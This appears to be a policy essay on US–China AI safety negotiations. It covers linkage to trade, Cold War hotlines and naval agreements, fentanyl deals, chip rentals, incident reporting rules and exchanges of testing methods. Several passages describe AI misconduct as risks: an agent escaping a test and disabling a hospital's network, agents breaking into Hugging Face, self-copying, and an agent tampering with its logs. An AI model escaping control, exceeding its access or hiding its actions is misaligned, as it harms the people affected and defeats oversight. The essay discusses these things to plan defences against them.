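The talks may face a harder test in January. If the truce collapses and Washington doubles its 20% tariff, but Chinese officials still attend meetings on AI incidents, their attendance will show that the talks are independent of trade. Another two-month extension would be better for both economies, but it wouldn't show whether the talks could survive a collapse of the truce.

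## Should AI safety be kept apart from trade?

Bessent and He Lifeng handle both tariffs and AI, and Beijing counts the AI talks as part of its trade consultations. Governments can share negotiators across subjects without issue linkage, which means making progress on one matter depend on concessions in another. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly asked for a trade concession in return for a safety measure.

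### How a second issue can make a deal possible

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known linkages of their day were attempts by a country with power in one area to get its way in another. They drew on the economics of exchange to offer a friendlier reason for linkage. If two countries care most about different issues, both can gain when each gives way on the one it cares less about.

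Suppose the United States wants China to report serious accidents at its AI laboratories, and China wants its companies to be able to rent more American chips. The numbers are invented, and zero means no deal.

| | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| China reports laboratory accidents | +3 | −2 |
| Chinese companies may rent more chips | −1 | +4 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

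China would refuse the first measure by itself and the United States would refuse the second, but both would accept the two together. A cash payment could replace the second measure, but Congress is very unlikely to pay China for accident reports.

Linkage can also discourage cheating. Suppose China would gain 2 by secretly breaking a safety agreement and lose 1 when the United States found out and ended it, so China would cheat. Suppose it would gain 1 and lose 3 by breaking a tariff agreement, so it would keep that one. If breaking either agreement ended both, China would gain 3 and lose 4 by breaking both, so it would do better to keep them.

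### How linkage can bring a deal down

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) showed that adding an issue can create a zone of possible agreement, meaning terms that both sides prefer to no deal, but can also destroy one. Suppose a warning line would be worth 1 to each country, so both would accept it. If China insists on adding a tariff cut worth 2 to China and −3 to the United States, the package leaves the United States 2 worse off than no deal. The United States refuses, and neither country gets the warning line.

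*Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) analyses a related trade-off. Linking an economic agreement to one on a public good, such as a cleaner environment, may bring more countries into the environmental agreement but drive some out of the economic one. With only two countries, the economic agreement ends if either leaves.

A linked agreement can also fail for more reasons. Suppose an AI agreement would have a 90% chance of surviving each year by itself, and a tariff agreement a 70% chance. If the failure of either ends both, and the two risks are independent, the AI agreement's chance of surviving one year drops from 90% to 63%, and its chance of surviving three years drops from about 73% to 25%.

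So linking a safety agreement to trade protects it if the main danger is deliberate cheating on safety, but weakens it if the main danger is a dispute over something else. Earlier talks between rivals give some idea of which danger is greater.

### Two Cold War agreements that stood alone

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from Khrushchev to Kennedy took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. Both governments had already proposed better communications, but as part of plans for general disarmament that had little chance of success. After the crisis, they negotiated the communications link separately. They signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, while still in dispute over Berlin, and opened a teleprinter link between Moscow and Washington that August.

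The United States and the Soviet Union first used their hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the scene. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. The hotline gave neither side a military advantage, so neither government had to compensate the other for agreeing to it.

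American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other in the 1960s, and some collided. The agreement on incidents at sea, signed in May 1972, bans simulated attacks on the other side's ships and requires captains to signal their intentions. Naval officers did most of the negotiating. When they couldn't agree on a minimum distance between ships, they left it out. The two governments signed it at the summit that also produced the first limits on nuclear missiles, but they made neither agreement depend on the other.

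The US and Soviet navies kept meeting every year to review incidents, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. In 1985 they met later than planned, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. Both navies had fleets around the world and didn't want to lose ships or men to a reckless captain.

Both agreements were cheap, which probably helped them survive as much as their separation from other disputes did.

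### Nixon and Kissinger's linkage

President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, tied arms control to other issues with the Soviet Union. Nixon wrote to his senior officials in February 1969 that real cooperation in one area could not last long alongside a crisis in another. The Soviet government wanted talks on limiting nuclear missiles, but Nixon delayed them in the hope of getting Soviet help over Vietnam and the Middle East.

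Moscow went on supplying North Vietnam. Under pressure from Congress and his own State Department, Nixon let the missile talks begin in November 1969 without the Soviet help on Vietnam he had wanted. President Johnson had already put the talks off once, after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968. While the talks were delayed, the United States tested missiles that could carry several warheads to separate targets. The 1972 agreement did not limit such warheads, and the Soviet Union later deployed them too. An earlier start might not have prevented this, because the Nixon administration wanted the new missiles.

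The spring of 1972 is better evidence for linkage. Nixon mined the main harbour of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, two weeks before he was due in Moscow, which gave Soviet leaders good reason to cancel. They received him anyway because they wanted the missile agreement, more trade with the United States and West German approval of a treaty on Europe's borders, and cancelling would have put these at risk.

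Congress tried a harder linkage in a law that took effect in January 1975, making normal tariffs for the Soviet Union conditional on freer emigration. Moscow rejected the whole trade agreement within days, humiliated by a public demand for what it had been conceding quietly. About 35,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1973, and about 13,000 in 1975. The decline had begun before the law passed, so the law wasn't the only cause, but it clearly failed to increase emigration.

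### The 2015 accord on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not knowingly support hacking to steal business secrets for commercial gain. Washington had linked the issue to sanctions. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat* that news reports that summer suggested the administration was ready to punish Chinese state companies and senior officials, which would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate.

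The best public figures come from the security company FireEye, whose *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it believed were working from China or for Chinese interests. Of these break-ins, 182 were at American organisations. The report charts how many break-ins were active each month from early 2013 to May 2016. Writers have since read different numbers from the chart, for example in MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016), Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* and a Cipher Brief article that covers only American targets.

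| Reading | Early level | Shortly before the accord | After the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review | Just over 70 (September 2013) | 10 (early September 2015) | Not given |
| Dark Reading | More than 70 (April 2014) | 40 (July 2015) | Fewer than 5 (May 2016) |
| Segal and Laskai | 60 (February 2013) | Not given | Fewer than 10 (May 2016) |
| The Cipher Brief | More than 60 (2013) | Just over 30 (early 2015) | A handful (2016) |

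The chart must count a break-in again in every month that the hackers remained active, because 262 break-ins over 40 months is an average of fewer than seven new ones a month. The figures that several writers call monthly attacks therefore include earlier break-ins.

The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. About nine tenths of it came before Obama and Xi made their promise, according to MIT Technology Review, while a little under half had come by July 2015, according to Dark Reading. The two figures may be compatible, since FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and suspected that Beijing wanted to avoid bad publicity.

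American pressure may explain the fall, which began around May 2014, when the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking. But Xi was also bringing the army's hackers under central control and cracking down on officers who sold their services. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement because of these reforms. The hackers may also have become harder to detect or moved to other targets. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a finding by the security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in early 2016.

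The accord probably had some effect of its own. An article in Lawfare cites an internal FireEye study that found a dramatic decrease after September 2015 in spying on Western genetic research, a field Beijing still valued highly. FireEye had no commercial reason to invent a decline, because it sells protection against hackers. Its executives blamed the drop in Chinese activity when they laid off about a tenth of the staff.

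In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the accord. Joyce also said that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015, and the Chinese government denied breaking its promise, Christopher Bing reported for Reuters. Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for why the hacking resumed. Beijing may have planned all along to move the work from noisy army units to more skilled spies in the Ministry of State Security. Or Chinese leaders may have decided that they had little to gain from the accord after the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment.

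Ross Rustici, an analyst at the security company Cybereason, favoured the trade explanation. He told C4ISRNET (2018) that China had made the promise for fear of sanctions or tariffs and saw less reason to keep it when the tariffs came anyway. The dates only partly fit this explanation, because Joyce said that Chinese behaviour had eroded over the past year, while the main American tariffs on China began in July 2018. The trade war probably didn't restart the hacking, though it may have made it worse.

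If Rustici is even partly right, a threat encourages good behaviour only while the target can still avoid the punishment. So China would have little reason to keep an AI safety promise made to avoid chip controls if Washington tightened them anyway.

### What China suspended in August 2022

Within days of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on illegal migration, criminal cases, cross-border crime, narcotics and climate change (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). None of these concerned Taiwan, except perhaps the military talks. The Chinese foreign ministry called the measures justified and not excessive (Wang, *China cancels range of US exchanges after slapping sanctions on Pelosi*, 2022).

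Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November, but the military and narcotics talks resumed only after they met in California a year later. Foreign Minister Wang Yi had warned the American climate envoy, John Kerry, in 2021 that an oasis of climate cooperation would sooner or later turn to desert if the rest of the relationship was a desert.

The cancelled meetings included the US–China talks on encounters at sea, which resemble the American–Soviet ones. Both had their own written agreement and regular meetings, so legal form doesn't explain why only the American–Soviet talks survived their worst crises. A more likely reason is that Chinese commanders object to American patrols near their coast and suspect that making the patrols safer would make them more frequent. They could therefore treat the meetings as a favour to the Americans, whereas Soviet admirals wanted protection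 for their own ships.

China could keep the AI Dialogue going during political disputes or suspend it, depending on whom Chinese officials think it benefits. If they think a warning system protects Chinese hospitals and power grids, they will expect suspending it to hurt China, but if they think it mainly helps Americans learn about Chinese laboratories, it will be an obvious thing to cancel in the next quarrel over Taiwan.

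China's list included no trade talks, though. Putting the AI Dialogue under the trade consultations exposes it to tariff disputes but may also protect it in a military crisis, when Beijing might want to keep its economic talks going.

### Fentanyl and tariffs

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, and Mexican gangs make much of it from Chinese chemicals. At a dinner in December 2018, Xi promised Trump that China would control the whole family of fentanyl drugs, and Trump put off a tariff increase. China imposed the controls the following May, and direct shipments to the United States nearly stopped. Chinese sellers then supplied more raw ingredients to Mexico.

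In 2022, Beijing suspended cooperation with the United States on narcotics because of a dispute over Taiwan. When China agreed to resume in November 2023, the United States lifted export restrictions on a Chinese police laboratory that it had blacklisted over abuses in Xinjiang. Trump imposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl in early 2025, and at Busan that October he agreed to halve it in return for more Chinese controls. On 10 November, China restricted exports of 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico.

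The exchange produced a specific Chinese measure within two weeks, which is more than years of complaints had achieved. Its effect on drug deaths is much harder to judge, because American overdose deaths had already fallen by about 27% in 2024, before either the tariff or the new controls.

Cooperation on fentanyl also shows how a safety measure can become a bargaining chip. The United States has eased or postponed a trade restriction three times in seven years to get Chinese help against the drug, and China withdrew that help once over an unrelated dispute. American officials are partly responsible, because they tied tariffs to a public health problem. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the fentanyl tariff did not authorise tariffs, so China no longer had to cooperate to get rid of the remaining 10% tariff, at least under that law.

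### Should Washington trade chips for safety commitments?

In a chips-for-safety deal, like the invented example at the start, Washington would license more chips, and Beijing would require its developers to test frontier models for loss of control and report serious accidents. China badly needs computing power, and a safety rule would be a relatively small concession. The United States has little else to offer that China wants as much. Its bargaining power will also shrink if it waits, because Chinese chips are improving.

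Nuclear energy provides a precedent for linking safety to trade. Countries that sell reactors and fuel generally require the buyer to accept international inspections, which gives the buyer a reason to allow them. An early deal shows the risk of leaving out this requirement. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor peacefully but did not have to accept inspections. It used that reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974.

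The United States couldn't take back the chips, too, if China broke its promise. In the earlier calculation, the trust that the United States needed rose from 0.29 to 0.55 if China could cheat and keep the chips. Extra chips would also help Chinese developers build the more capable models that the safety rules were supposed to contain.

The other objection is that safety would become a favour that Beijing could withdraw. Suppose a testing rule is worth 1 to China for its own protection, and Chinese officials see an even chance of trading it for a concession worth another 4. Adopting the rule now gives them 1, while holding it back for a deal gives them 5 half the time, or 2.5 on average, even if they never adopt it when the deal falls through. An American offer could therefore delay a rule that China would otherwise have adopted on its own.

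Renting would answer the objection about recall better than selling. The United States could cut off a data centre in Malaysia if a Chinese customer broke the terms, so it would need a level of trust closer to 0.29. It couldn't, however, take back a model the customer had already trained. Renting would be easy to arrange under the November rule, because large rentals now need a licence and officials could approve capacity in small blocks. Each licence could require the customer to test its models and let outsiders check the results. A company that refused would lose only its own licence, and the warning line between the governments would stay open.

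Chinese companies have just seen how quickly Washington can end such rentals, so they might not value the offer highly. Politics is a bigger obstacle, since Bessent is still defending the chip controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls a grand bargain on AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

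On balance, it makes sense to keep accident warnings and basic safety talks out of any trade bargain, because both countries benefit from them even if they get nothing else in return. Trade concessions are easier to justify in exchange for something China would otherwise refuse, such as letting foreigners inspect its laboratories, but only if Washington can withdraw them later.

### Ways to protect the talks

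American trade officials have already designed a similar arrangement for ordinary goods. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that the two countries could treat a small group of "non-sensitive" products, such as American crops and Chinese consumer goods, separately when new trade actions come up, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. The two presidents could likewise give the AI Dialogue a separate mandate, with a written promise not to suspend it over tariffs, chips or Taiwan. Such mandates have a mixed record. One protected the American–Soviet naval talks and another failed to protect the American–Chinese ones in 2022, but breaking a written promise would at least embarrass the side that did it.

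The evidence is somewhat better for keeping the same technical staff in place. American and Soviet naval officers understood the problem they were discussing and had a professional interest in solving it, and their meetings outlasted several changes of leader. The AI talks still depend heavily on two presidents. The Straits Times reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents needn't intervene in every dispute. Each side could start by giving a few engineers and career officials the authority to settle technical questions.

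The Moscow–Washington hotline is the best evidence that a channel can work during disputes. Operators on both sides have sent test messages around the clock since 1963, often passages from literature. They don't need political permission to answer, because answering is their daily job. Installing the equipment is not enough, since China has left military lines to the United States unanswered in several crises. Regular tests of the AI line would show, before an emergency, whether anyone was answering.

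Fixed meeting dates also have a good record between Washington and Moscow. Besides holding annual naval reviews, the two governments created a commission in 1972 to discuss complaints about their missile agreements and required it to meet at least twice a year. It kept meeting in the early 1980s, while the Reagan administration was publicly accusing the Soviet Union of violations. A government can still refuse to attend a meeting with a fixed date, but it has to cancel openly instead of letting the talks lapse. The only deadline for the AI Dialogue was "November", with no day specified.

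Unofficial expert talks are the easiest to keep going, because governments don't have to take responsibility for them. The Tsinghua–Brookings meetings continued despite the suspensions of 2022. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. Neither government has turned these red lines into law.

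Cold War evidence suggests that such contacts can do more than produce statements. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, in Kazakhstan. The Reagan administration was refusing to negotiate a complete test ban, partly because it said nobody could check one. American scientists had the sensors running within about two months. But Gorbachev had approved the visit, and unofficial AI experts would need similar permission to test anything inside a Chinese or American laboratory.

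## Which agreements could work with little trust?

A government needs little trust to make an agreement if it would lose little when the other side cheats. It loses almost nothing by answering a phone call, even if the caller lies, but it could lose a great deal by holding back a frontier model while a rival secretly trains one. The agreements open to Washington and Beijing fall roughly in this order, from those that need the least trust to those that need the most.

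| Agreement | What the two sides exchange | How cheating would show | What a cheat gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warnings about accidents that cross the border | The victim's records reveal an attack nobody reported | Time, or a cover story for hacking |
| Shared risk terms | Definitions | Officials apply the same word differently in a real case | Almost nothing |
| Testing methods | Ways to check a model before release | The other side repeats a test on a public model and gets a different result | Technical know-how |
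| Action against criminals and terrorists | Warnings about misuse, help with investigations | Known hackers go on working undisturbed | Hackers it can disown |
| Human control of weapons | Promises about who decides | Probably not at all before a war | Speed in battle |
| Limits on training or deployment | Restraint at the frontier | Missing chips, unexplained computing work or a surprisingly capable model | Possibly a lasting lead |

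Writing definitions takes even less trust than running a warning line, but the line is what makes the definitions urgent.

### An AI agent shuts down a hospital

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical damage or large financial losses. He gave VOA the example of an unintended AI cyberattack that disables a hospital. In such a case, an AI agent could escape from a test in San Francisco, lock patient records at a hospital in Chengdu, and continue spreading through the hospital's network.

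If a cybersecurity incident shut down a Chinese hospital's systems, the hospital would notice first. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident, and give most other operators four. Officials in Beijing would therefore know within hours that a hospital was down, and perhaps that the traffic came from American servers, but not why it had happened.

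The company in San Francisco may not know that its agent is responsible. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Once the company finds out, a California law gives it 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as an incident under that law only if it causes death or injury, so the company might not have to report it if the doctors managed with paper records. State officials can pass a report on to the federal government, but they don't have to.

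| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| China's cybersecurity incident rules, since November 2025 | The operator of the affected network | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most others |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53), since January 2026 | The AI developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The AI developer | 72 hours |
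| US federal law of 2022 on cyber incidents, once its detailed rules apply | Operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours |

The Chinese rules would help less if the countries were reversed. It is unclear whether a developer in Hangzhou whose agent damaged a hospital in Ohio would have to report it, because the duty falls on the operator of the network that suffers the incident. China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers models that escape control, but it is only advisory. Beijing therefore receives reports from victims faster than California receives them from developers. An incident channel depends on developers telling their national government within hours, which is why Triolo puts domestic reporting rules first.

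The two governments would then have to agree on what triggers a call. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. By that standard, Washington would call as soon as it learned the agent was inside the hospital's network, whereas Chan's standard might let it wait until the agent did serious harm. The Hugging Face break-in would have met Triolo's standard but perhaps not Chan's.

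An early call gives the hospital a chance to disconnect its machines before the agent reaches them. But agents that work online all day may often stray onto foreign sites, and officials who receive forty trivial alerts a week will stop reading them. The governments could handle minor cases with a written notice and save calls for agents that their developers can't stop or that have reached a hospital or power grid. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

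Sisson also separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Investigators will need that distinction later, but an official on duty when an incident happens can't reliably tell which it is and shouldn't delay a call to find out.

A hotline needs competent people to answer it. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said before the September summit that its usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff work through the existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. Neither country's institute is an obvious choice. The American one, CAISI, belongs to the department that restricts chip sales to China, and the Chinese one, CnAISDA, is a network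 of research bodies with no emergency role. The national computer emergency teams may be better suited because they already handle attacks on hospitals.

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the people who understand frontier models mostly work for companies and universities, while governments have the power to manage a crisis. She would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and build a fuller crisis system later. In the hospital case, the American contact would need the home number of an engineer who could shut the agent down, and permission to tell Beijing about the agent overnight, before the Treasury opened.

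### What the caller can keep secret

The hospital needs to know which internet addresses the agent is using, how to recognise its traffic, whether it is still running and how to block it. It doesn't need the model's weights, the purpose of the test or the names of the company's other customers. A short standard form would let the American official send the necessary facts without having to decide under pressure what else was safe to share.

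The hardest detail to withhold is how the agent got in. If it used a software flaw that nobody knew about, the hospital needs to know about the flaw to fix it. But Beijing would also learn from the warning that an American model can find such flaws. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, call this "unintended capabilities disclosure" and distinguish it from proliferation, the spread of information about how to build more dangerous systems. Each government also has reason to fear that the other's spies would use the flaw before everyone had fixed it. One compromise is to tell the software's maker immediately, so it can send a fix to all its customers, and to give the other government only temporary protective instructions.

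A government could abuse the channel by presenting a deliberate attack as an accident. Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 30% chance that the hospital attack was accidental. They expect Washington to call promptly after 80% of real accidents, but to call and falsely claim an accident after only 20% of deliberate attacks. A call raises their estimate to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. Silence lowers it to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.56), or about 10%, so once both sides expect calls, an honest government that fails to make one looks guilty.

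If Washington were just as likely to call after a deliberate attack, the call would not help Beijing tell whether the incident was an accident. Details make lying harder because Chinese engineers can compare the American account with the hospital's own records. If the American instructions stop the agent, even a deliberate attacker would have ended its own attack. That protection is weaker against spying, because a spy who had already copied the records would lose little by helping to stop the agent.

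If one side fails to send a warning, the other will usually find out too, because the victim can trace the traffic, although the investigation may take weeks. In the meantime, the hospital is no worse off than it would have been without a channel, provided its staff kept up their own precautions. Godek and Elmgren propose a joint review after each incident, in which both sides could ask why a call came late and correct the threshold.

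### Agreeing on words

Both governments have already signed one common description of the danger, the Bletchley Declaration, from an international summit in Britain in November 2023. It warns of risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", as quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). The declaration doesn't specify how much control over a model must be lost before anyone has to act. Liu Chong's proposal for a common language addresses that missing threshold.

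In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, which they read in the original languages. They coded each document for the risks and governance measures it covered, using an adapted version of AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. Then they rated the overlap between the two countries on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

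The topics with strong or moderate overlap included the transparency of algorithms, the reliability of AI systems, the involvement of many groups in governance and the use of AI to improve safety. Reliability looks the most useful for the AI Dialogue because it covers software failures in hospitals and power stations, and engineers can discuss it without first settling political arguments.

The method shows that documents from both countries mention the same subject, but not that the countries agree about it. A Chinese regulator and an American company can both call for transparency when the regulator wants access for the state and the company means a published report. The sample also contains more than twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and the researchers gathered it in April 2024, before Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. American policy has changed so much since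 then that the list is more useful as a source of topics than as a description of what Washington now wants.

Agreeing on definitions requires little trust because neither side can gain much by cheating on them. The main danger is that the two sides settle for vague wording so they can hold a signing ceremony. They could test the wording on past incidents. For example, each side could classify the Hugging Face break-in separately, and then they could compare answers.

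### Exchanging tests

Warnings help only after an accident. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in his 10 November speech would be a step in that direction. But in The Straits Times' report of the speech, he named no specific tests and no rule that either country would have to adopt.

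In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that each side present its own methods without asking for anything in return, an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel". Their short list of risks covers cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and failures such as defective code that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. Technical staff would compare test procedures, ways of keeping a model inside a safe environment, and "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

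An exchange of this kind needs little trust because neither country has to restrain itself in the expectation that the other will too. A country could cheat mainly by sharing little of value while learning from what the other shares. To make such cheating visible, both teams could run the same test on a model whose weights are public. If the Chinese team finds that the model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and the American team finds 40%, they can discuss the discrepancy without either side revealing a secret model. Neither government would learn from the results what the other's unreleased models can do.

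The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States stood to benefit if Soviet weapons were harder to misuse, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

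Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, take that example from the work of Jeffrey Ding and ask which parts of AI safety resemble it. They considered four dangers. Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give a malicious partner a chance to do harm, for example by planting a back door in shared software. They judged four areas of research against these dangers:

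- Research on verification came out well, because checking a claim about a system needn't make the system more capable.
- Shared protocols, such as safety frameworks and definitions of an incident, also came out well, because they mostly write down what both sides already know.
- Shared infrastructure was harder, since a computing cluster built for safety research can also train dangerous models.
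- Evaluation, meaning tests of what models can do and how safe they are, was harder too.

The last judgement counts against exchanging tests, as Bessent wants to do. To find out whether a model could help make a weapon, testers have to get its best performance out of it, and the techniques they use may also improve the model for every other purpose. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which began as a simple prompt, raised scores on many tasks and is now part of how some models work. A precise test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress. A serious test of hacking skills can reveal what a country knows about its own defences.

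Bessent could avoid most of these problems by choosing tests carefully. Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in comparing the systems that monitor and restrain a model than in testing the model itself. For instance, engineers could exchange methods for catching an agent that tampers with its logs without discussing how well their newest agents hack. This would also address the danger that has worried both governments since the Hugging Face attack.

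The study relies on expert judgement, not on an experiment or a record of leaks from past projects, and it doesn't try to measure the benefits of each area. None of its 22 authors works at a Chinese institution, and Chinese security officials might rank the areas differently, especially on inspection.

### Criminals and terrorists

After the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Xiao considers this the most promising area for early cooperation, starting with cyberattacks and biological misuse. She suggests that the governments identify protected kinds of infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber operations that neither would accept. They could also make their labels for AI-generated content compatible, so that police in one country could recognise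 a fake made in the other.

Biology is the easier of the two areas to agree on, because a homemade pathogen would threaten both populations and neither government would gain by protecting the person who made it. If a company in Shenzhen noticed a user asking its model for help with a dangerous virus and ordering materials from a supplier in Boston, police in the two countries would have good reason to talk to each other.

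Hacking is harder to cover in an agreement because the line between criminals and the state is unclear. In 2024, leaked files showed that I-Soon, a private company in Shanghai, had sold hacking services to Chinese police and intelligence agencies. A government that promised to pursue AI-assisted criminals could leave such contractors alone, or denounce them as criminals if they were caught. The United States also employs contractors for cyber operations. The two governments would therefore do best to begin with cases where the victim is plainly civilian and no intelligence service has a use for the attacker, such as fraud against pensioners or ransom demands on hospitals.

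Each side could look for cheating by tracking whether the other follows up on the cases it receives. If American police send fifty well-documented cases and China acts on two, the Americans have learned something about Chinese intentions while giving up little. They would lose more if the files revealed how they had found the suspects, so they should leave that out.

Publicly available models limit what either government can do. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, no agency can take them back, and the user can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander would welcome joint research on making open models safer but would not use the talks to press China to abandon them, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. That is sensible advice for a first agreement, but determined criminals could still use open models, which are their easiest route to misusing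 AI.

### Two promises about weapons

At Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. Bucknall and colleagues say the two leaders also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems. The quoted words are narrower, because a military could follow them while using AI to interpret radar data or recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision.

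MacCarthy and Schonander stress that the declaration was not a formal agreement and that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. The two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but each had its own reasons for the policy, which is why the declaration needed so little trust. An American president doesn't want software to start a nuclear war, whatever rule the Chinese military follows, so he would not regret keeping his promise if China broke its own.

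The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 covers far more, but its wording is much less certain. Bessent described it in two ways in a single interview quoted by AsiaOne, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first version would require a person to take part even when software picks a route for a supply truck, while the second might allow a drone to attack a single vehicle by itself if commanders didn't consider that major.

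The Chinese account of the meeting, published by Xinhua the same day, supports neither version. Its one sentence from Xi on the subject says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The sentence follows remarks on drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud, and doesn't mention weapons or military decisions. Xinhua reports that Trump asked for closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". When NBC asked Trump what minimal limits he and Xi had in mind, he replied that they hadn't discussed definitions, according to *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026).

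Xi may well have agreed with what Bessent described. "Always under human control" can include weapons, and Chinese officials may prefer a general principle to a military rule that American lawyers could cite against them. But the 2024 statement appeared in both countries' official accounts, while the 2026 understanding rests on one official's memory of a conversation. If a Chinese drone boat fired without orders next year, Beijing could deny breaking any promise.

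Even a written rule would be very hard to check. A weapon that waits for a human command looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. Inspectors would have to examine the command systems, which both militaries guard more closely than almost anything else. The chance of detecting a violation before a war is therefore close to zero. In the earlier formula, this raises the trust required back to two thirds, at least for a government that would give up a real advantage by complying.

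The size of that advantage varies. The two countries give up little by requiring human approval of a nuclear launch, since neither plans to fire within seconds. But ships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. Neither navy will give up those guns because of Bessent's interview. Human involvement can also mean different things. An officer might approve each shot, or approve a list of targets in advance and leave the rest to the software.

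Kitsch Liao told VOA that there still aren't concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war, and that they should be worked out before such an error does terrible harm. Officers from both countries could work through a few together without revealing any real system. They might imagine two patrol ships, each with software that mistakes the other's turn for an attack, and discuss when a person has to step in. The results would fit naturally into the memorandum on military crisis communications that, according to CBS News, the two governments agreed in September to sign.

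### Limits on training and deployment

A limit on frontier AI would require much more of both sides. They might agree not to train models above a certain size, or not to release a powerful model before it passes certain tests. Trump has rejected such a limit for now. A side that cheated could gain a lead that the other never closes, so no sensible government would accept a limit without verification.

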